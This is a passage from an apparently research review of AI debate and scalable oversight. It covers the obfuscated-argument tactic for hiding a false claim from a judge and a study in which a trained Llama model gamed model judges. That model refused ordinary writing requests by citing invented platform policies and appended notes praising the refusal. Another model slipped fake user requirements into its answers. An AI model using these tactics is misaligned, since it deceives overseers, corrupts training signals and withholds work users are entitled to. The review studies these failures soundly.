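They also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims, A and "if A, then F", is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false.) Alice then supports each claim with two more, using new uncertain statements, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. Bob can't find it unless he can determine whether the uncertain statements are true.

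Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, for every question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument that couldn't be refuted in time and looked no different from an honest one. The honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

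This is evidence that such arguments exist outside cryptography, but it doesn't show how often they would win. The researchers built the examples themselves and published no win rates. A reply in the comments says nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tactics, such as ambiguity and changing the subject.

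Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive many flaws. This condition covers much less than the PSPACE result suggested, because that result is for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real experts often know an answer from experience, and any explanation a layperson could follow may be too long for the experts themselves to check.

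### Debates that end too early

An honest debater who knows every relevant fact can also lose if the debate is too short to present them all. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey modelled this with a game that resembles the MNIST game. The world is a list of features, and each debater may reveal N of them. The debaters can't lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge updates a probability estimate after each revealed feature, and the debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate wins.

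The true answer wins if it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all, but with N + 1 features the judge's error can be the maximum possible on the scale.

Suppose an answer is right only if 20 conditions hold, and the judge considers each of them 50% likely. In a debate with ten turns per side, the honest debater shows that ten conditions hold. This raises the judge's probability from about one in a million to one in 1,024, so the judge still rejects the right answer. The opponent can win by using all ten turns to state irrelevant facts. With 20 turns per side, the honest debater could show that all 20 conditions hold, and the probability would rise to 100%.

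A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the other side a turn or more to rebut. For some questions, partial evidence is useless. For example, if the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of conditions hold, the judge's confidence stays at 50% until the last condition is known.

Debate works better when the pieces of evidence are independent, as when someone weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a car. Their weights then add up on a logarithmic scale. Each debater presents the strongest pieces for their side, and the judge's error equals the difference between the total weights of the evidence each side had no time to present. A short debate therefore does little harm if the omitted evidence is weak or balanced.

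Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the speaking order as a test that needs no answer key. If optimal play leads the judge to 40% in one order and 80% in the other, a skilled debater might give an answer that is wrong by at least 20 points. The test would suit the smaller mathematics project, where the critic always spoke last.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a game that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, even against an opponent with unlimited power. In its simplest form it has three steps:

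1. Alice writes out her whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

Alice, who makes the argument, has to spell out every claim, so she can't hide a mistake in one that nobody can check. If her argument has 1,000 steps, her opponent Bob checks all 1,000 and finds the false one, but the judge checks only one step, however long the argument is. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which a separate copy of a debater answers questions without having seen the rest of the debate. A debater who makes up an argument along the way would give inconsistent answers.

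The honest side must therefore be able to write the complete argument in a form that people could check, and to predict accurately how people would judge each step. During training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of human judgment, and a person judges only the disputed step.

The first requirement means that the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument, though it may be too long for the judge to read. This excludes arguments too large for anyone to write down, which were much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal.

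People also disagree about whether a step is right, so in a second version of the game, Alice states how likely a person is to accept each step. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

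Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem requires that if all the probabilities of human verdicts change by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human verdicts needed then grows with $K^2$ and not with the length of the argument. But the constants in the published rules are so large that even $K = 1$ requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. And if every step is essential, $K$ can be as large as the number of steps, so the number of verdicts can again grow with the length of the argument.

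### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. The account below uses the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem.

In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob had to choose the subclaim to attack, which he can't do if he doesn't know where the mistake is. Now Alice, the prover, chooses, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The game has $d$ levels of subclaims:

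1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which says how likely each combination of true and false is.
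4. A program draws one combination from this distribution and works out whether it makes the current claim true or false.
5. Alice earns or loses points depending on how this result compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the game returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
7. At the last level, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the remaining claim. The human judge evaluates it, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

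Alice's reward at level $k$, counting down from $d$ to 0, is

$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}} .$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability for the current claim, and $m_k$ is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The number $a_k$ is +1 if Alice said the probability was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The constant $\rho$ comes from the stability assumption and is normally larger than 1, so later rounds count for more.

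Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims that all have to be true, but one is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0%. For the subclaims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Every draw from this distribution contains a false subclaim, which is consistent with his 0%, so Alice earns nothing.

She then has to pick a subclaim, to which Bob has given a probability of 99%. If she says this is too low and the judge decides the next round, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. In the older game, Bob would have had to find the false subclaim, and would have succeeded once in 100 attempts.

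### The stability assumption

The same defence also defeats some honest arguments. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is wrong about the main claim by 100 percentage points but about each subclaim by only one, so Alice can win only 0.01 in the next round by exposing him. Nothing in the rules separates this argument from the obfuscated one, and both are rejected.

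Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover to find a less fragile argument. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in each subclaim's probability leads to the wrong conclusion about the claim with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If a claim is split into 100 subclaims that must all be true, $\rho$ is 100.

By contrast, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 40 out of 60 did. To overturn the majority, Bob has to reverse ten of the 40. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he is wrong by 25 percentage points about each of the 40 studies. This gives $\rho = 4$, and Alice can pick any of these studies and win a substantial reward.

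Stability is more plausible for a conclusion drawn from many uncertain pieces of evidence than for a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. In software, the prover might supply enough tests that the program is probably correct even if some tests are unreliable.

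Only honest provers need the stability assumption. If an argument is unstable, a good estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from benefiting from it, but an honest prover with the right answer may also lose.

### What the theorem guarantees

An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, earns at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on average against any estimator. For every prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward $V$ down to

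$$V \le \frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta ,$$

where $\eta$ can be made small by giving the estimator more computation. A prover who is right more often can therefore earn more. The estimator works by making its probabilities indistinguishable from the truth for a prover of that ability, so it doesn't have to know the truth itself.

The estimator's computation is comparable to the prover's only when claims have few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation is proportional to $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 1,536 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten.

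The training result uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best reply. If both players are close enough to this equilibrium, the prover's answers are correct with probability above $1 - 5\varepsilon$.

For $\rho = 4$, five levels and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096. The guarantee requires the players to come within 0.0000024 of the best possible results, and the stability and knowledge assumptions to fail on no more than about two questions in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the training signal appears only about once in $\rho^d$ debates, which is 1,024 here. Letting Bob attack subclaims at random would be far worse, taking 100,000 debates with ten subclaims per level.

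### From optimal play to training

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. The proof constructs it by gradient descent, correcting its probabilities wherever the prover can distinguish them from the truth. Each correction uses the right answers, which would take exponential computation to find, so nobody can run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary training run would have to find a similar estimator from the rewards alone.

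They recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against a near-best response. Nobody knows how close the players in DeepMind's mathematics runs came to an equilibrium.

The theorem also assumes that the human verdict at the last level is correct, so it does not protect against the judge hacking seen in the mathematics runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems systematic human errors and the possibility that a debater hides information in its subclaims.

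### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game. Both players started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and could read the story each question from the QuALITY test was about. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as judges in place of a human.

The estimator trained after every round of debates to lower its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's labels. An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The prover trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

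Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model changed little from its starting point. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds and did no better.

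Guan and Hou's experiment can't support their general conclusion that the game's incentives don't lead to strategies models can learn, and that the problem is structural rather than one of scale. Their 1-billion-parameter prover received only about 20 updates over at most 100 rounds. It also had no examples of good decompositions to imitate, and a model that can't split a claim sensibly gives the estimator nothing useful to evaluate. By contrast, the 2024 run on the same reading test used a larger model and first trained it on example speeches.

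The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned to exploit much, although the paper's abstract describes players that exploit weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou planned to compare the method with a model that answers directly and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report no results for either, and no accuracy for the final answers. They acknowledge that they didn't test obfuscated arguments and that their debates were too shallow for most of the interesting cases. The experiment does show that the method doesn't work straight away with small models and little training.

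It also departs from the theory in ways that matter for interpreting the failure.

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | may be dishonest, and gains what the prover loses | "trusted", and learns to match the judge's labels |
| Stability | the claim survives small errors in its subclaims | a majority vote over repeated checks of the last claim |
| Average reward of a prover who always lies | at most slightly above zero | negative |

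Repeated checks reduce noise in the judge's labels without making arguments less fragile, so the experiment did not test whether stable arguments would help.

The paper also misdescribes some earlier work, though this doesn't affect its measurements. The 2018 proof of the PSPACE result gives debaters unlimited computing power, but Guan and Hou write that the result holds for debaters with limited power. In the original game, the opponent chose which subclaim to examine, not the judge as they say. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* was written by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, and most of its debates were between people, but Guan and Hou list it among experiments with language models and name Michael, Shlegeris and Perez as its authors. Their entry for a 2019 paper by Perez has a different title and different co-authors from Kovařík and Carey's citation.

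### What a safety case would need from training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one that combines theory with experiments. According to Guan and Hou, the paper proposes fine-tuning an existing language model through a form of debate that meets the theory's requirements, but reports no such training.

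Prover-estimator debate would require training that brings both players close to equilibrium. The developer would also need evidence that the prover can find stable arguments on the questions the system will face, and can answer the subclaims in those arguments. Benchmark accuracy can't provide this evidence for questions without an answer key.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the prover's average reward as a sign of success, since a prover that is often wrong can't match an honest prover's reward against a good estimator. Against a weak estimator, a dishonest prover could earn just as much, so a developer would have to keep training new estimators against the finished prover and check that none lowers its reward. A low reward would also be ambiguous. In Guan and Hou's run, the prover earned little because neither player had learned the game, but an honest prover with only unstable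 arguments could have earned the same reward.

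## Open motions and questions without checkable answers

In the mathematics runs, researchers could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct solutions, but an open motion, such as whether the state should subsidise preschool, has no answer key. They can measure only whether a speech persuades an audience or whether another model rates it highly.

### Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, with the aim of holding a live debate against a champion. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe the finished system. Both sides have 15 minutes to prepare, then give two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The language models of the time could not do all this alone, so IBM divided the work among four modules:

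1. Argument mining searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence. Neural networks ranked the sentences, and other methods worked out which side each one supported.
2. A knowledge base supplied arguments that fit many motions, such as the point that bans create black markets. People had written or edited these texts.
3. The rebuttal module listed claims the opponent might make, looked for them in a transcript of the opponent's speech, and picked a response.
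4. The construction module removed repetition, grouped the arguments by theme and arranged them in a fixed template.

Across 78 test motions, mined sentences made up 41.8% of the system's words, material from the knowledge base 27.0% and stock phrases 17.6%. Most of the rest was rebuttal. The system anticipated the opponent's claims, but it didn't search through possible exchanges or learn by playing against itself.

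Crowd workers read opening speeches without knowing their origin and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each was a good opening speech. According to *Up for Debate*, a news summary of the work, Project Debater averaged 4.1 and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on speeches averaged 3.2. Expert human debaters scored slightly higher than Project Debater. Speeches that only strung together mined arguments that people had checked scored lower, so Project Debater's framing and arrangement probably helped.

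A second test covered more of the debate by showing readers Project Debater's opening speech, a human expert's opposing speech, and the system's next speech. On 50 of the 78 motions, readers gave the system at least 4 out of 5 when rating whether it performed decently. But the expert had recorded the opposing speech in response to someone else, so the expert wasn't trying to refute Project Debater.

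In February 2019, Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, before a live audience. The winner was whoever gained more votes during the debate. Beforehand, 79% of the audience favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater could win over at most 21% and Natarajan 87%. Natarajan won, but because he had more votes to gain, the result is weak evidence of which speaker argued better.

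Besides the lack of a clear winner and the number of possible moves, Slonim and colleagues give two more reasons why the methods that had worked in Go didn't suit debate. There were too few recorded debates to learn from. Debaters also have to win with arguments the audience can follow, whereas a Go program can win with moves no person understands. They concluded that people still prevailed in debate, which was a fair description in 2021, when GPT-2 was among their baselines.

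### TreeDebater

By 2025, a language model could write a whole debate speech, and researchers could use search to decide what it should argue. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built TreeDebater, a system that keeps two kinds of tree.

It builds rehearsal trees before the debate. The root of each tree is a claim that the debater might make. A language model writes several counterarguments to it, then replies to those, and so on down to a fixed depth. Two scoring models rate how strongly each argument attacks the one above it and supports the one two levels up, which belongs to the same side. The program then works from the bottom of the tree to the top and computes a strength for every argument $x$:

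$$f_k(x) = f_0(x) - \gamma \max_{x'} f_{k-1}(x') .$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the argument's own score, $x'$ runs over the counterarguments to it, and $k$ is the number of further turns to consider. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later turns, because a debater may not answer every point. The formula assumes the opponent always picks the strongest reply.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the debater has to choose between two claims, each with one serious objection.

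| Claim | Own score | Objection's score | Score of the best reply to the objection | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Claim A looks better by itself, but the debater has no good answer to the objection to it. After accounting for the reply, the objection to A is worth 0.70 and the objection to B only 0.35, so B is the safer claim.

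During the debate, TreeDebater records the exchange in debate flow trees, much as human debaters take notes. These trees show which claims the opponent has attacked and which attacks still need an answer. The system uses them to list possible actions: proposing a new claim, reinforcing an old one, attacking a claim or rebutting an attack. It then searches the rehearsal trees for prepared material for each action, and a language model chooses among the actions and drafts the speech. The system revises the draft using comments from a simulated audience, and adjusts its length until a text-to-speech program can read it within the time limit.

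TreeDebater searches like a chess program, passing scores up from the leaves of its tree. Unlike AlphaZero, it doesn't learn from the results of its debates. Its scoring models rate how one argument bears on another and don't predict who will win.

Wang and colleagues compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, an earlier system in which four model-based agents search for material, analyse it, write and review. Both systems ran on the same language model, either Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. In one test, people heard two versions of the same debate stage. In the other, they heard full debates and voted before and after.

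| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single stages: TreeDebater better, tie, worse | 27, 16, 17 | 33, 20, 13 |
| Average persuasiveness, TreeDebater and Agent4Debate | 3.69 and 3.54 | 4.01 and 3.47 |
| Full debates: votes that moved towards each system | 46% and 13% | 40% and 30% |

If the ratings are independent, a split of 27 to 17 could easily be due to chance, while 33 to 13 probably isn't. The full debates covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek, and each debate had three listeners. With DeepSeek, listeners found TreeDebater slightly less persuasive than its rival in the rebuttal and closing stages.

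The ratings also don't show how much the trees contributed. Agent4Debate regularly ran over time, and the researchers cut off whatever exceeded the limit, so some of TreeDebater's advantage may come from finishing its speeches. In another experiment they removed the trees, but they reported only how this changed the mix of actions. Without the flow trees, the system used fewer kinds of action and lost track of earlier points. The experiments didn't include a comparison with the same language model writing several speeches and keeping the best, which would show whether planning is worth the extra computation.

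The listeners' own opinions also made it harder to compare the systems. On four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won whichever system argued for it.

### AI systems against debate champions

People are no longer more persuasive than models in written conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about one of ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

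The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did an average of eight hours of paid research each, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

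Hackenburg and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to persuade by providing information. They didn't add tree search or train the models against an opponent, so the result is evidence of what existing models can do with a suitable prompt. We can't conclude from it that search or self-play makes a model more persuasive.

Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Forty-three of the debaters were coached: they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the models to human reply length and speed, the models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

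A model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their impression that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

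A large shift in opinion is poor evidence that the persuader is right. The experiment rewarded movement towards a proposal chosen in advance, and would have rewarded it just as much if the proposal had been bad. A model could also persuade one audience to support a policy and another to oppose it, though at most one of them would be right.

Each participant heard only one side, as in consultancy, so nobody pointed out the false claims. An opponent might have, but it could also make dozens of claims per conversation, and the audience would have to sort through both sets. The critic in DeepMind's mathematics runs found a similar way to win when it had no word limit. The limit that stopped it resembles the one that removed the models' advantage here.

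Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Training on a model judge's scores

In training, the judge is usually another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when a model learns from such a judge on general instructions, including creative writing. With no answer key, they used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard".

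The experiment had three stages:

1. The gold standard gave about 164,000 responses a score from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the scores. Some gave a score at once. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the gold standard's.
3. Three further models, among them the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained with reinforcement learning to earn high scores from a small judge. The gold standard then scored their responses to new instructions.

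Every model learned to exploit judges that didn't reason. The judge's scores approached the maximum, while the gold standard's scores rose and then fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

With judges that reasoned at length, the gold standard's scores kept rising too, which looked like real improvement. But when Liu and colleagues read the trained Llama model's responses, they found that it had stopped following users' requests. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a marker suggesting the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned this very request. It did the same in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but gpt-oss-120b still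 scored these responses highly.

The trick also worked on another judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a reference model. The trained Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%), but only 39.1% on the part with difficult prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. It had learned to add requirements that its own response already met, and GPT-4.1 often mistook them for the user's. An 8-billion-parameter model thus scored near leading models of 2025 by deceiving the judge, so its score doesn't show that it could write as well as they did.

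Testing the judges' agreement with the gold standard beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason scored 85.9. Yet gold-standard scores fell with training against the larger judge and rose with training against the smaller one. Scores also fell with reasoning judges that hadn't imitated the gold standard's reasoning. One possible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold standard also learns its errors, so both overrate the same answers.

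The attack was less effective on Arena-Hard for the two Qwen models that trained with the same kind of judge. The experiment also had no critic. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the response didn't contain the essay, though the judges already had both the request and the response and did not flag the omission.

### The argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky

The question of whether a judge can withstand a strong search for persuasive text predates these experiments. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Richard Ngo (2021) took up the 2018 proposal's comparison with Go and hoped that one line of debate between very capable models could represent the whole tree of arguments.

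He thought debates between people were a poor guide because human debaters can't foresee enough of the tree of possible arguments. He suggested imagining debaters who consult a large team of experts before every statement. Such debaters would rarely make small mistakes by accident, so a judge could treat a small mistake as a deliberate lie and decide the debate on it. If an honest debater occasionally lost by bad luck, developers could run the debate many times.

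Ngo also pointed out that human reasoning seems to have developed largely for arguing with others, yet works well enough for science. He added that, for safety, it needs to track the truth only closely enough to detect catastrophes. He wanted debaters to make testable predictions, because people argued for thousands of years with little progress outside mathematics until they began to rely on experiments.

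Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied in the comments. He described a system that writes sentences and learns from a person's rating of each one. He wrote that a person's ability to recognise good arguments is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". Human judgment developed under pressure from human persuaders, so a much stronger search will probably find arguments that make it fail, perhaps in ways nobody can understand.

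He supported this with some statistics. Let $V$ be the true value of an answer, $D$ the rater's error and $U = V + D$ the rating. If $V$ and $D$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of an answer with rating $u$ is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_D^2} .$$

If $V$ has variance 1 and $D$ has variance 10, an answer rated 11 has an expected value of only 1. As Gao and colleagues also noted, this kind of noise doesn't make additional search harmful.

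Searching for highly rated answers does harm when the rater is far less reliable about some kinds of answer than about others. Suppose quality and rating error both have a variance of 1 for ordinary answers, but one answer in a thousand is of a strange kind whose rating error has a variance of 100. An answer rated 3 is almost certainly ordinary, with an expected quality of 1.5, while an answer rated 20 is almost certainly strange, with an expected quality of about 0.2. A search that moves from answers rated 3 to answers rated 20 therefore lowers the expected quality. The fake refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b fit this description, since ordinary training data would contain few responses with an invented policy attached.

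Ngo agreed with nearly everything in this argument and gave it as one of his reasons for liking debate. He hoped an opponent would let people judge more complex arguments than they could alone. He expected that debate would also fail at some level of search, but perhaps only after it had helped researchers find a better method.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that having an opponent changes much. An argument can change how the judge thinks about everything that follows, whereas in Go everyone knows the rules and no stone can alter the board to make a reply impossible. If people have such weaknesses, he argued, somebody must first correct them, and that correction is what achieves alignment, while debate only searches for whatever people approve of.

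The later experiments support Yudkowsky about judges without an opponent, at least when the judge is a model. DeepMind's mathematics runs partly support Ngo, because a critic kept the judge accurate for longer. The remaining dispute is over how much a critic helps when its objections can't be checked like a step in a calculation.

### Whether gains in mathematics carry over

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a DeepMind paper, predicts that debate will be most useful for "fuzzy" tasks. Even programming is partly fuzzy, because code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. An AI agent's work on one task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read during training. The paper therefore expects developers to train on the verdicts of model judges whether or not they use debate, so debate would only have to do better than a judge working alone.

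Debate training is also promising because its rewards did not require an answer key, so the same procedure could run unchanged on policy questions.

The first argument against transfer to open questions is that their conclusions can rest on many pieces of weak evidence, so refuting one point seldom settles the matter. For example, a critic of an essay on rent control can nearly always name a weakness, but the judge still has to decide how much it matters and how much weight to give to tenants, landlords and future residents.

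The judge's own opinion is a second obstacle. On several of TreeDebater's motions, one side won regardless of who argued for it. A proposer that chooses its own answer and trains on verdicts like these could get more reward by learning which side the judge already prefers than by learning to argue better. A capable judge often leans towards the right answer in mathematics, but there is less reason to expect that on a contested policy question.

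The mathematics results seem more likely to transfer partly to open questions than fully or not at all. An essay on rent control contains claims that a judge with the sources can check, such as what a study found or whether a percentage is correct. A critic could expose mistakes in these claims much as it does in a calculation. The mathematics results offer little guidance on how well this would work when an essay weighs values and weak evidence.

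As of October 2026, no published project appears to have trained a proposer and a critic by debate on open-ended tasks, although a small or recent one may exist. Elasky and colleagues used only tasks with known answers, and the DeepMind team left fuzzy tasks to future work.

Two related methods train a writer and a critic on free-form text, but neither rewards the critic for persuading a judge. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a criterion that it expects the text to fail, and a separate validator checks whether the text meets it. The results are used to train both models through direct preference optimization. Forceful language shouldn't help this critic, but the method needs criteria that a validator can check reliably.

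*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic to help a writer model improve its drafts. The writer produces a draft, the critic comments on it, and the writer revises. The critic earns a reward only if its comment identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the revision improves that aspect of the text. Training alternates between the two models so that the critic's comments continue to match what the writer can fix. The method still relies on a fallible judge to decide whether the text improved.

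The DeepMind team suggests testing debate on fuzzy tasks by training with small models and measuring the result with a more powerful judge that plays no part in the training. The fake refusals show how this could mislead, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training the Llama models and still rated them highly. Researchers would also need people with enough time and access to sources to check the claims in a sample of the answers.
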